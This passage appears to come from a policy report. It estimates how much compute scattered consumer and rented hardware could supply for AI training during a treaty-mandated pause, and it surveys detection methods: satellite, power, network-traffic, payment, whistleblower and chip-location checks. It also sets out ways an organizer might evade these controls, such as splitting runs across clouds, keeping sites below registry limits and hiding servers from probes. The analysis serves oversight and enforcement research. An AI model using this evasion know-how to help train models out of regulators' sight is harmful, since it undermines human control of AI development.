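An organizer with money could rent machines instead of recruiting volunteers. Vast.ai lists machines ranging from home PCs to data-center servers. Salad recruits gamers, who earn small rewards while they are away from their computers. Akash and io.net run marketplaces that use cryptocurrency.

The networks' advertised sizes are the companies' own claims and can measure very different things. A total may include every machine ever signed up, although only those online now can take a job. One GPU may appear on two marketplaces. Owners also have a reason to register fake machines if a network pays tokens for availability. If 70% of the listed GPUs already have customers, only 30% are idle. An organizer could outbid the existing customers, but that would raise the price.

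The estimate below assumes, as a guess, that the four marketplaces have 50,000 real GPUs in total, worth 0.1 H100-equivalents each. Some of those GPUs would also be in clusters that a registry covers. Each marketplace is also a single company or network that the authorities could order to refuse training jobs.

### Growth

At current rates, the world's consumer hardware would not double until the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Doubling by 2035 would mean growth of about 8% a year. Nvidia's gaming cards have improved at a similar pace. The 5090 is 27% faster than the 4090, which came out 27 months earlier. Demand for AI chips also makes consumer devices more expensive, because both use memory from the same manufacturers.

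If AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, gaming GPUs would fall from 16% of the AI stock at the end of 2026 to 7% a year later. If a pause stopped the production of AI chips, this percentage would slowly rise instead. If gaming hardware grew 8% a year, it would add roughly half a million H100-equivalents in the first year, nearly all of them spread over millions of homes.

### How much an organizer could get

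If gaming GPUs were available 60% of the time, as earlier studies found for desktop computers, those switched on at any one time would equal about 4 million H100s, though some would be in use for games. Past projects reached far less. The 612 computers that applied to join Pluralis-8B equaled perhaps 100 H100s. Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs at its pandemic peak would equal about 10,000 H100s if they were average cards of today. On the same assumption, the 20 million or so GPUs that mined Ethereum, a tenth of the assumed number of gaming GPUs, would equal 700,000 H100s, but their owners were together earning at least $17 million a day.

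The final table gives peak speeds in H100-equivalents, before losses from pooling. The rows on smuggled chips, A100s and professional servers use sales or trade estimates, but the shares applied to the A100s and the servers are assumptions. The categories overlap (a rented 4090 is also a gaming GPU), so adding the rows would count some hardware twice.

| Category | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
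| All gaming GPUs | 2 million | 7 million | 15 million | assumed 100, 200 or 300 million cards, worth 0.02, 0.034 or 0.05 each |
| Gaming GPUs with at least 24 GB | 300,000 | 900,000 | 1.8 million | assumed 2, 6 or 12 million cards, worth 0.15 each |
| Gaming GPUs an organizer could get | 100 | 10,000 | 700,000 | turnout for Pluralis-8B, Folding@home and Ethereum mining |
| Phones | 2 million | 10 million | 25 million | assumed 5 billion phones at 0.4, 2 or 5 trillion FLOP per second |
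| Other laptops and PCs | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | assumed 1.5 billion machines at 0.33, 1 or 3 trillion FLOP per second |
| Desktops with large unified memory | 15,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 | assumed 0.5, 2 or 5 million machines, worth 0.03 each |
| Professional servers below the treaty's limit | 40,000 | 420,000 | 1.3 million | assumed 0.1%, 1% or 3% of the late-2026 stock |
| A100s and A800s that owners might sell | 30,000 | 100,000 | 320,000 | assumed 10%, 30% or all of the 2022–2023 sales listed by Epoch AI |
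| AI chips smuggled into China | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| GPUs on rental marketplaces | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | assumed 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 GPUs, worth 0.1 each |

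## Effective capacity of a pool compared with a frontier cluster

Peak speed is a poor guide to what a pool could train. Scattered machines spend much of their time switched off or waiting for data, and a model learns less from each operation they perform. A better measure is effective capacity, the amount of centralized compute that would train an equally good model in the same time. It is the product of five factors:

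effective capacity = devices × peak speed × share of time available × share of peak achieved × training efficiency

The result is a speed in FLOP per second. Multiplying it by the length of a training run gives effective FLOP, the total compute that one cluster would need to train the same model.

These losses multiply. Suppose a pool's devices are on 60% of the time, reach 20% of their peak speed while on, and improve the model a tenth as much per operation as a single cluster would. The pool's effective speed is then only 1.2% of its nominal speed.

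### Lost time and lost speed

The number of devices should include only machines that owners would contribute and that have enough memory for their part of the model. Peak speed means the rate for dense 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums, which is about 34 trillion FLOP per second for the average gaming card in use. Anderson's 60% is still the best figure for the availability of home desktops.

Even in a data center, chips run well below their peak speed in training, and Epoch AI assumes 30% of peak for a frontier site. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues measured 24.2% across the whole network during its fastest stretch. The stages that Pluralis ran alone reached 36–39%, while the five middle stages, which included outside contributors, reached 19–22%.

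The GPUs in those middle stages were busy less than half the time on average. A typical node spent 139 milliseconds waiting for data for every 276 milliseconds of computing. Nodes with fast GPUs and slow connections waited 1.5 to 2 times as long as they computed. Some of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept extra machines in these stages so that departures would not slow the run.

Training efficiency, the last factor, is how much the model learns from each operation. Pluralis had to weigh it against speed during the run. The final stage was the slowest and held up all the others. Adding machines would have sped it up, but the extra copies of the stage would have drifted apart and slowed the model's learning. Avraham and colleagues judged that this would have outweighed the gain in speed. Past some point, adding hardware can reduce a pool's effective capacity.

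### Rahman's estimate of training efficiency

Rahman built a simulator that predicts training efficiency from published experiments. It covers small professional servers, each just under the draft treaty's limit, with connections of around 100 megabits per second. One set of factors accounts for spreading out the hardware and another for the size of the model:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

effective FLOP = FLOP performed × η × χ

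| Factor | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | replicas train alone between exchanges | 0.90–0.98 |
| η_comp | replicas compress their updates | 0.99 |
| η_rep | the run averages the updates of many replicas | 0.15–0.90 |
| η_act | nodes that share a model compress the activations they exchange | about 0.56 with eight stages, on conservative assumptions |
| χ | the model is too small for its compute | 0.21–0.98 |

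The penalty for infrequent synchronization grows with the logarithm of H, the number of steps between exchanges:

η_H = 1 − α log₁₀(H)

For a model with 250 billion parameters, Rahman sets α at about 0.05, so taking 50 steps between exchanges causes a loss of about 8.5%. The factor for compression comes from Covenant-72B, whose participants compressed their updates about 146-fold. The evidence for this factor is thin because no equivalent model was trained conventionally for comparison.

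Having many replicas usually lowers η more than any other factor. Rahman describes the loss as a landscape in which training moves downhill. If two replicas descend into parallel valleys, averaging their updates may put the model on the hill in between. The penalty shrinks as models get larger, a pattern Rahman takes from the scaling study by Charles and colleagues.

Splitting a model across nodes means no node has to hold a full replica, but each link between stages may cause some loss. A loss of about 8% at each of the seven links between eight stages would compound to the factor of 0.56 in the table. Pluralis found almost no loss in its own tests of subspace compression, though it only tested models with up to a few billion parameters.

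The last factor, χ, accounts for the nodes' limited memory. A given amount of compute has an ideal balance between model size and the amount of training text, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. If the nodes can't hold a larger model, the developer can only spend extra compute on more text, which helps less and less. Rahman finds that training on 7 times the ideal amount of text per parameter gives a χ of about 0.63, and 51 times gives 0.21. Rahman considers this penalty too large for mild cases, because developers often choose to train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

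For runs above 10^25 FLOP, χ can matter as much as the number of replicas. In the simulated run that corresponds to Llama 3.1-405B, η is 0.15 and χ is 0.32, so only about one operation in 20 counts toward effective capacity. In the two largest runs, which synchronize every three steps, η is about 0.4 but χ falls below 0.3.

Slower connections also raise the cost. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP, counted after η but before χ, would cost about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $119 million at 30 megabits. Network delay hardly matters in these simulations, because sending an update takes far longer than the delay.

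Rahman concludes that a developer with up to two years could use unregistered hardware to exceed the training thresholds in the draft treaty (with about $1.6 million of hardware), the EU AI Act ($31 million) and California's SB 53 ($3.8 billion). These costs apply if unregistered clusters are limited only in speed. Rahman proposes limiting their memory as well, which would make a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive.

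Exceeding a compute threshold is easier than producing a model of the corresponding quality. After the adjustment for model size, Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Rahman also writes that distributed runs could match current frontier models. That is hard to reconcile with the adjusted figure, even allowing for centralized developers also training on more text than is optimal.

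All these values are uncertain at large scale. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more replicas. Rahman calls the extrapolations mostly pessimistic, but some other assumptions favor the developer. For example, the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repetition, and the simulator assumes every node finishes its work on time.

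### Epoch AI's simpler rule

Epoch AI extrapolated from the same scaling study using only the number of nodes. Its starting point is that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute as one for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 nodes need

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much compute, for an efficiency of about 0.17.

This rule gives higher efficiencies than Rahman's model at the sizes where the two overlap. It gives 0.50 compared with Rahman's 0.37 for 34 nodes, and 0.29 compared with 0.15 for 625 nodes. Part of the difference is that Rahman's figures include losses from compression and infrequent synchronization.

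The rule is also very sensitive to its starting point. The study's fitted curve for a 2.4-billion-parameter model suggests a penalty of about 1.25 at eight replicas instead of 1.5. With that starting penalty, 10,000 nodes would need only 2.7 times as much compute. Nobody has tested the rule with anything close to 10,000 replicas.

### Two pools that existed

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second. By the standard formula, that is

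6 × 8.6 billion × 170,000 ≈ 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

The centralized system that Avraham and colleagues used for comparison processes about 6.7 tokens for every trillion FLOP of peak capacity. At that efficiency, an H100 would handle about 6,600 tokens per second, so the whole network did the work of about 26 H100s. Outside contributors probably supplied a little under half of the network's peak speed, so their share was worth about 11 H100s. Both H100 counts are slightly too high because they leave out the harm that unreliable machines did to learning.

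By this comparison, each of the 26 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly a third of its peak.

Folding@home was far larger. Epoch AI multiplied its reported peak by 100 days:

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That total is about what GPT-4's training took, but it doesn't account for losses. The reported speed is x86-equivalent, and the native speed was perhaps half as high. The sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes would then leave less than 2 × 10^24 effective FLOP, about half of what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. Folding@home's volunteers also never sustained the peak for close to 100 days, as far as the records show. On the other hand, its figures were based on slow GPUs, and the same number of today's cards would have a much higher peak speed for AI arithmetic.

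### A million gaming cards

A pool of one million gaming cards would have more than three times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak. The table shows the effective capacity of such a pool under three sets of assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per card (trillion FLOP per second) | 34 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of time available | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of peak achieved | 10% | 20% | 35% |
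| Training efficiency | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Effective capacity (FLOP per second) | 3.4 × 10^16 | 7.2 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^19 |
| Equivalent number of H100s in one cluster | 100 | 2,100 | 56,000 |
| Effective FLOP in 100 days | 2.9 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The low case uses the average gaming card, the middle case a card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and the high case one with at least 24 gigabytes. There may be only about 6 million cards with at least 24 gigabytes in use, so the high case would need one in six of them. The middle case uses 20% of peak because Pluralis-8B's middle stages achieved that, and 35% is close to what a data center achieves.

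The training efficiencies come from Rahman's results, where η and χ multiply to between 0.08 and 0.12 in the two largest simulated runs. This supports a middle value of 0.1. The worst simulated result is 0.05, and the low value halves it to allow for the harm that splitting a model might do. The high value assumes that splitting the model removes the penalty for small models and does little harm itself. Even 0.1 may be too high, because Rahman's nodes are powerful servers and a pool would need many more home computers to do the same work.

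Memory could limit the pool further. A model well matched to the middle case's 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP would have about 230 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. A single layer as wide as GPT-3's takes up 29 gigabytes during training, twice the memory of the middle case's cards. The organizers would have to split layers, move part of the data into the PCs' ordinary memory, or train a smaller model.

The high result is over 500 times the low one. Training efficiency accounts for a 16-fold difference, far more than any other factor, and has the least evidence at this scale. The factors are unlikely to all be at their best or worst at the same time, so the true range is probably narrower.

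In the low case, a million home computers would train more slowly than the couple of dozen servers behind Covenant-72B. In the middle case, they would deliver about twice DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 100 days. In the high case, they would deliver more than twice the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the 2025 model GPT-5.

### The distance to the frontier

A frontier cluster is one of the largest sites, or groups of linked sites, that developers use to train their most capable models. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the training speed of one such site, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Growth in line with the world's AI compute, about 2.6-fold, would bring the largest clusters to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP per second each by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and developers that link several sites could train faster.

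| Pool | Share of a frontier cluster, December 2025 | Share of a frontier cluster, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| One million cards, low | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| One million cards, middle | 0.24% | 0.09% |
| One million cards, high | 6% | 2.4% |

The figure for Fairwater assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the estimates for gaming cards. If both used 16-bit arithmetic, the pools' shares would double.

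Adding more cards would not close the gap. Even if efficiency stayed the same as the pool grew, matching the late-2026 cluster would take 1.1 billion cards in the middle case, over five times the assumed number of gaming GPUs in use. In the high case, it would take 42 million cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, seven times as many as probably exist.

### Electricity

A pool would also use far more electricity per unit of training. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so at the conversion rate above it performs about 240 billion useful FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's example of a gigawatt-scale site that trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP implies a similar figure of about 350 billion if the run takes 100 days.

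If a gaming PC with a middle-case card draws 300 watts, it would contribute about 4 billion effective FLOP per joule and use 60 times as much electricity as the H100 for the same training. With 600,000 of its million cards switched on at any time, the pool would draw 180 megawatts to match H100s that draw 3 megawatts. In the high case, a PC drawing 600 watts would still use about seven times as much electricity as an H100 for the same training.

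At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each owner would pay about $65 for electricity over 100 days, and the million owners together would pay $65 million. A company could buy the same training from a data center for much less, but it might not be able to do so during a pause.

### How long a run can usefully last

A slow pool can partly compensate by training for longer. In the middle case, a million cards would match a centralized run of 10^24 FLOP in 16 days and one of 10^25 FLOP in about five months. But the pool would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two days, because legal thresholds are based on the number of operations the chips perform, regardless of how much the model learns from them.

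Very long runs have a drawback while technology is improving. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more time for training but means using older chips, older algorithms and a smaller budget. If these improve at a combined rate of g per year, a run that lasts T years achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Separating g into its parts gives the formula for the longest worthwhile run:

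T = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + investment growth)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Rahman compares current growth with growth under a treaty that slows AI development without stopping it.

| | Yearly growth now | Rate | Yearly growth under the treaty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.37-fold | 0.315 | 1.06-fold | 0.058 |
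| Software efficiency | 3-fold | 1.099 | 1.5-fold | 0.405 |
| Investment | 3.5-fold | 1.253 | 1.03-fold | 0.030 |
| Total | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest worthwhile run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

A pause would therefore make it worthwhile to train for about two years, because waiting for better technology would bring much less benefit.

This result depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold a year while hardware and investment slowed as Rahman assumes, the longest worthwhile run would be about ten months. If algorithms stopped improving, it would be more than 11 years, and the limit would instead be how long the organizers were willing to wait.

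Epoch AI uses a different version of the formula and puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months today. This version leaves out investment growth because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. That applies even more to decentralized pools, which machines can join at any time. Leaving out investment growth under Rahman's treaty raises the limit only slightly, to about 26 months. A pause would then lengthen the longest worthwhile run about threefold, compared with more than fivefold in Rahman's version.

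Over 740 days, the middle-case pool would produce about 4.6 × 10^25 effective FLOP, slightly more than it took to train Llama 3.1-405B. A frontier cluster of late 2026 would produce about 150 times as much in 100 days. The pool would also have to last for two years. If computers stayed for 91 days on average, as they did in an early study of volunteer computing, the organizers would have to replace the whole pool about eight times.

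A longer run needs fewer machines and people, but it also gives the authorities more time to discover it. Rahman expects some developers to accept that risk, but finds that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

### Five to ten percent of the world's phones and computers

Plan A, the proposal for tracking AI chips, is part of *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

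According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that one frontier run would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The hardware counts allow a rough test of this estimate. In the middle estimates, gaming GPUs, phones, and other personal computers add up to about 18.6 million H100-equivalents. Five to ten percent of that would peak at 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP per second. If the devices achieved 1.2% of their peak speed, as in the middle case for gaming cards, their effective capacity would be 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

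How long the devices would need depends on what counts as a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. If that run is Covenant-72B, a frontier run takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the devices would need 8 to 17 months. Plan A's estimate is reasonable by that definition. But matching 100 days of training on the extrapolated late-2026 cluster would take the devices 10 to 20 years.

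Both calculations overstate the pool's capacity. More than half of the pool's speed comes from phones, which are badly suited to training. Without phones, the shorter estimate doubles to between 18 months and three years. The pool would also consist of some 330 to 670 million devices, so it would almost certainly train less efficiently than a million gaming cards.

According to Astral Codex Ten, it is barely imaginable that even the Chinese government could enlist so many devices, and impossible that it could do so secretly. But the share needed would fall if people owned much more computing power. Plan A therefore suggests that governments could cap production of consumer hardware with tradable permits, or require chips that can't train AI, if production were on course to roughly double.

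## Detecting training spread across many sites

A government could not secretly enlist hundreds of millions of phones, but a training run on a few dozen servers might go unnoticed. In Rahman's simulations, 34 nodes of 16 chips each are enough for 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and each node could sit in an ordinary office building.

The clues depend on who organizes the run. An open volunteer project asks the public for computing time, as Folding@home did. A paid marketplace rents machines from many owners, who may not know what their hardware is computing. A well-funded organization working in secret would buy its own servers and keep each site below the registry's limit. Covenant-72B combined the first two, since anyone with suitable hardware could join and the network paid participants.

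| | Volunteer project | Paid marketplace | Secret organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical site | a gaming PC | a gaming PC or a few servers | up to 16 H100s |
| Payments | almost none | many small payments to owners | chip purchases, rent and wages |
| Who knows about the run | anyone interested | the customer, perhaps the marketplace | staff, perhaps suppliers |
| Public presence | website, software, progress reports | public service, private jobs | none |

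### Buildings, heat and electricity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how hidden AI chips become harder to find as facilities shrink. If nobody tries to hide them, most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable, mainly by satellite. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

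Smaller facilities are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Smaller facilities are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Many ordinary businesses also draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

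The figure of 10,000 rests on a single test of satellite images, in which a program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a more thorough search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But they cannot rule out undiscovered facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators are actively hiding them. Ownership records give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips, since analysts have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for.

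The sites in a pool would be much smaller than any of these. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 20 kilowatts, and a gaming PC draws a few hundred watts whether it is training a model or running a game. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover consumer GPUs, but nothing in their analysis suggests that a satellite or a utility company could identify volunteers' homes. Physical signs would expose a secret organization only if it put too many chips in one place. Inspectors might use them to find a marketplace's larger data centers, but they couldn't tell from a building's heat which customer is using the chips inside.

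Electricity meters are more useful at sites that inspectors already know about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of ordinary training in simulated data center power use. When operators didn't try to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a site that only served existing models would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. Such meters could help stop a registered data center from secretly joining a pool, but they can't find an unregistered one.

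### What encrypted traffic gives away

An internet provider can see how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses, even if the content is encrypted. This monitoring can reveal more about scattered training than about training in one building, because scattered training sends its updates over the public internet. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a cluster's distinctive traffic stays on its internal network, where outsiders can't see it.

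Periodic synchronization would produce a regular pattern in network traffic. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged 2-gigabyte updates about every 21 minutes. With 17 participants in a typical round, a provider would have seen each one send and receive a total of some 34 gigabytes per round, around the clock for weeks. Each participant's uploads alone came to about 136 gigabytes a day. Because everyone synchronized at the same time, a provider with several participants among its customers could have noticed their bursts coinciding. A pipeline produces steadier traffic because its nodes pass on activations continuously. Pluralis-8B's contributors also had to keep contacting Pluralis's own machines, and that shared destination would probably have been the clearest sign.

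There seem to be no published measurements of how reliably a provider could spot a decentralized run among ordinary customers. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) is the closest study. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The study used the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets to identify which type of model the devices were training. But distinguishing training from video calls, backups and other internet traffic is harder than distinguishing one kind of training from another.

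Research on cryptocurrency mining gives a better idea of the error rates. Recall is the share of miners that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. *Enhancing DeCrypto* (Koumar, Plný and Čejka, 2023) searched for regularly repeating traffic on the Czech research network. Recall was 69–89% and precision 83–96%, depending on how long the detector watched, although the paper's text gives precision as 100%. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.99 on a score that combines recall and precision, but it was tested on laboratory data with about as much mining traffic as normal traffic, and real networks contain far less mining. *Detection of cryptominers in the wild*, Deelen's 2019 master's thesis, reported 98% recall but only 20% precision, so four out of five alarms were false.

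Precision falls when the target is rare. If n of N households take part in a run, and a detector flags a share r of them and a share f of everyone else, then

precision = r × n / (r × n + f × (N − n)).

*Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) reports false-positive rates below 1.5%. Suppose a detector for AI training had a 1.5% false-positive rate and found 90% of participants, and that 100,000 of a country's 100 million households took part. It would correctly flag 90,000 households and wrongly flag about 1.5 million. Police could not search that many homes, and only about 6% of the flagged households would be taking part.

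A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Shi and colleagues send each suspicious server the kind of request a miner would send and see whether it responds like a mining pool. This reduced false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. The check should also work on an open training run, because its servers have to respond to new participants, but a secret organization could set its servers to ignore unknown machines.

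Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against states and non-state groups, because a run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second per node, below the average American home upload speed. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes each node's computing and bandwidth use as indistinguishable from that of other work. That may be true of a node viewed alone, but a provider can also see which addresses the node contacts.

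Screening everyone's traffic would greatly reduce people's privacy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a study of encrypted conversations with AI assistants in which researchers reconstructed 27% of the responses and worked out the topic of 53%, without breaking the encryption. A government that collected packet records to look for training could learn a lot about what people ask their chatbots. It would need much less data if it looked only for connections to servers it already suspected.

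### China's search for cryptocurrency miners

Chinese authorities took this narrower approach when they cracked down on mining in 2021. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that officials in Jiangsu province identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining and about 137 megabits per second of outgoing traffic related to mining pools. That averages 30 kilobits per second per address, about 1/400 of what a Covenant-72B participant uploaded on average.

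Such small flows were enough because miners usually connect to pools, and investigators can trace those connections to a location and then to an electricity account, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Total power use would have been a poor clue because the miners accounted for about 0.01% of Jiangsu's electricity demand. In neighboring Zhejiang, officials looking for misuse of public resources screened 4,699 suspicious addresses and linked 184 to 77 public bodies, CoinDesk (2021) reported. Inspectors then visited 20 of those bodies.

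In January 2022, four months after the authorities promised to eliminate mining, China still had 21.1% of the world's Bitcoin hash rate, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures in Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reports another data provider's estimate of 14% for late 2025. The Block found that many large sites had closed after the crackdown, while a growing number of small operations, some of them in homes, were using GPUs to mine coins other than Bitcoin.

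A banned training run would be easier to trace than mining if it relied on servers known to the authorities, because it would send those servers far more data than mining does. Its participants might also give up sooner. China's miners had a steady income and cheap surplus electricity, whereas volunteers would take a legal risk without pay. But a secret organization could run its own servers, and investigators would then have no known address to start from.

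### Following the money

Bittensor's public ledger shows which accounts received TAO for training Covenant-72B, but not the owners' names. Investigators could look for them in the records of exchanges where the owners sold their tokens, since many countries require exchanges to check customers' identities. A participant who rented eight B200s owed about $1,200 a day, so anyone who relied on rewards to pay for them had to sell a lot of TAO. The server rental company would also have billing records.

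Payments to the owners of single gaming cards would be much harder to notice. If training paid about as much as Ethereum mining did, a little over a dollar a day per card, the income would hardly stand out in a bank account. But paying a million owners at that rate would cost over $1 million a day, so investigators would do better to look for the paying customer. A marketplace that handled the payments could identify the customer's account. Volunteers receive no money, so financial records would contain little about them.

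A secret organization has to buy its hardware. Rahman puts the cost of matching Llama 3.1-405B's training compute with small nodes at $441 million, and considers private purchases on that scale easy to detect in a market economy. Smaller runs are harder to detect this way, because exceeding the draft treaty's training limit takes only about $1.6 million of hardware, and many companies spend that much on servers for ordinary reasons.

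Someone could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. Banks also report suspicious patterns of smaller deposits, and all the reports go to a single agency, which can connect deposits at different banks. Cloud companies have no comparable system. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a divided run, but that detection will be difficult unless the companies share information. In 2025 they judged that work on identity checks for cloud customers was moving too slowly.

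Sharing such records would expose confidential business information. Many honest customers also use several clouds, so flagging everyone who does would produce mostly false alarms. Regular exchanges of large updates between two customers' machines would be a more informative sign.

Records of chip sales avoid some of these problems. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of leading AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think authorities could track every new AI chip from the factory to its final site, even when a buyer orders only a few. Tracking would make it hard for a secret organization to expand after a pause began, but it would not find chips that had disappeared earlier or cover the gaming cards that millions of people already own.

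### Insiders, inspections and chip locations

The table gives Rahman's ratings of the other countermeasures, assuming governments put them into practice. They are judgments, not measured detection rates.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
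| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme |

Rahman recommends all of these except the speed caps, which would slow down everybody's internet connection.

Whistleblowers are most useful against a secret organization. Spreading hardware over many sites requires more people to buy, install and repair it, and any of them could report it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance of at least one report is

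1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, the chance is about 10% for a group of 10 people and 63% for a group of 100. In practice, an organization would choose people it trusted, which lowers p.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog post summarizing Rahman's research, argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and could not keep all its technicians quiet. In the full paper's simulations, however, even a 10^26 FLOP run needs only 4,706 nodes, and a 10^25 FLOP run needs 34. A few trusted technicians could maintain 34 nodes, so whistleblowing is a much better safeguard against the largest runs than against those that barely exceed a legal threshold.

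Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman suggests a similar program for unauthorized training. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose training by a state, because a state can watch its employees closely and punish them for talking.

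*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds staff interviews and national intelligence work, which doesn't depend on the other country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine monitoring built around AI chips, but they expect methods that rely on people to keep working because such a network would have many accomplices. This is convincing for a volunteer project, whose members know what they have joined. On a marketplace, thousands of owners could contribute without knowing enough to report anything. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people a developer needs. The development teams they cite are large, with 287 people listed as contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini.

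Inspections work best after a tip. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's sites, up to 18 a year. If a network of 625 nodes, the number in Rahman's simulation of Llama 3.1-405B, were spread among a million similar buildings, 18 random inspections would have about a 1% chance of finding a node. A 50% chance would take around 1,100 inspections. Searching random homes for gaming PCs would be even less practical and far more intrusive.

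Inspectors might find a server used in the training run and still be unable to prove a violation. A server with 16 H100s is legal under the draft treaty if it operates alone, and MIRI points out that its owner could deny doing anything prohibited. Inspectors would need evidence linking it to other nodes, such as connection records or a copy of the shared model. They could then use that link to find the rest. Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo could continue without any nodes that inspectors seized.

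Location checks would give inspectors a better starting point. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server is limited to

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away, and several servers can narrow down the area. The method can show that a chip has left the country, but will rarely identify a building, so inspectors would still need the address in the registry. If many chips stopped answering, that would be a warning in itself.

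Current chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can add it later only to chips that already have suitable firmware. Rahman expects the gap to last as long as today's chips remain in use. Extending the checks to gaming cards would cover volunteers' hardware, but it would also let governments track the location of private PCs. Buterin's proposal was designed to avoid such tracking.

### Finding an open run and stopping it

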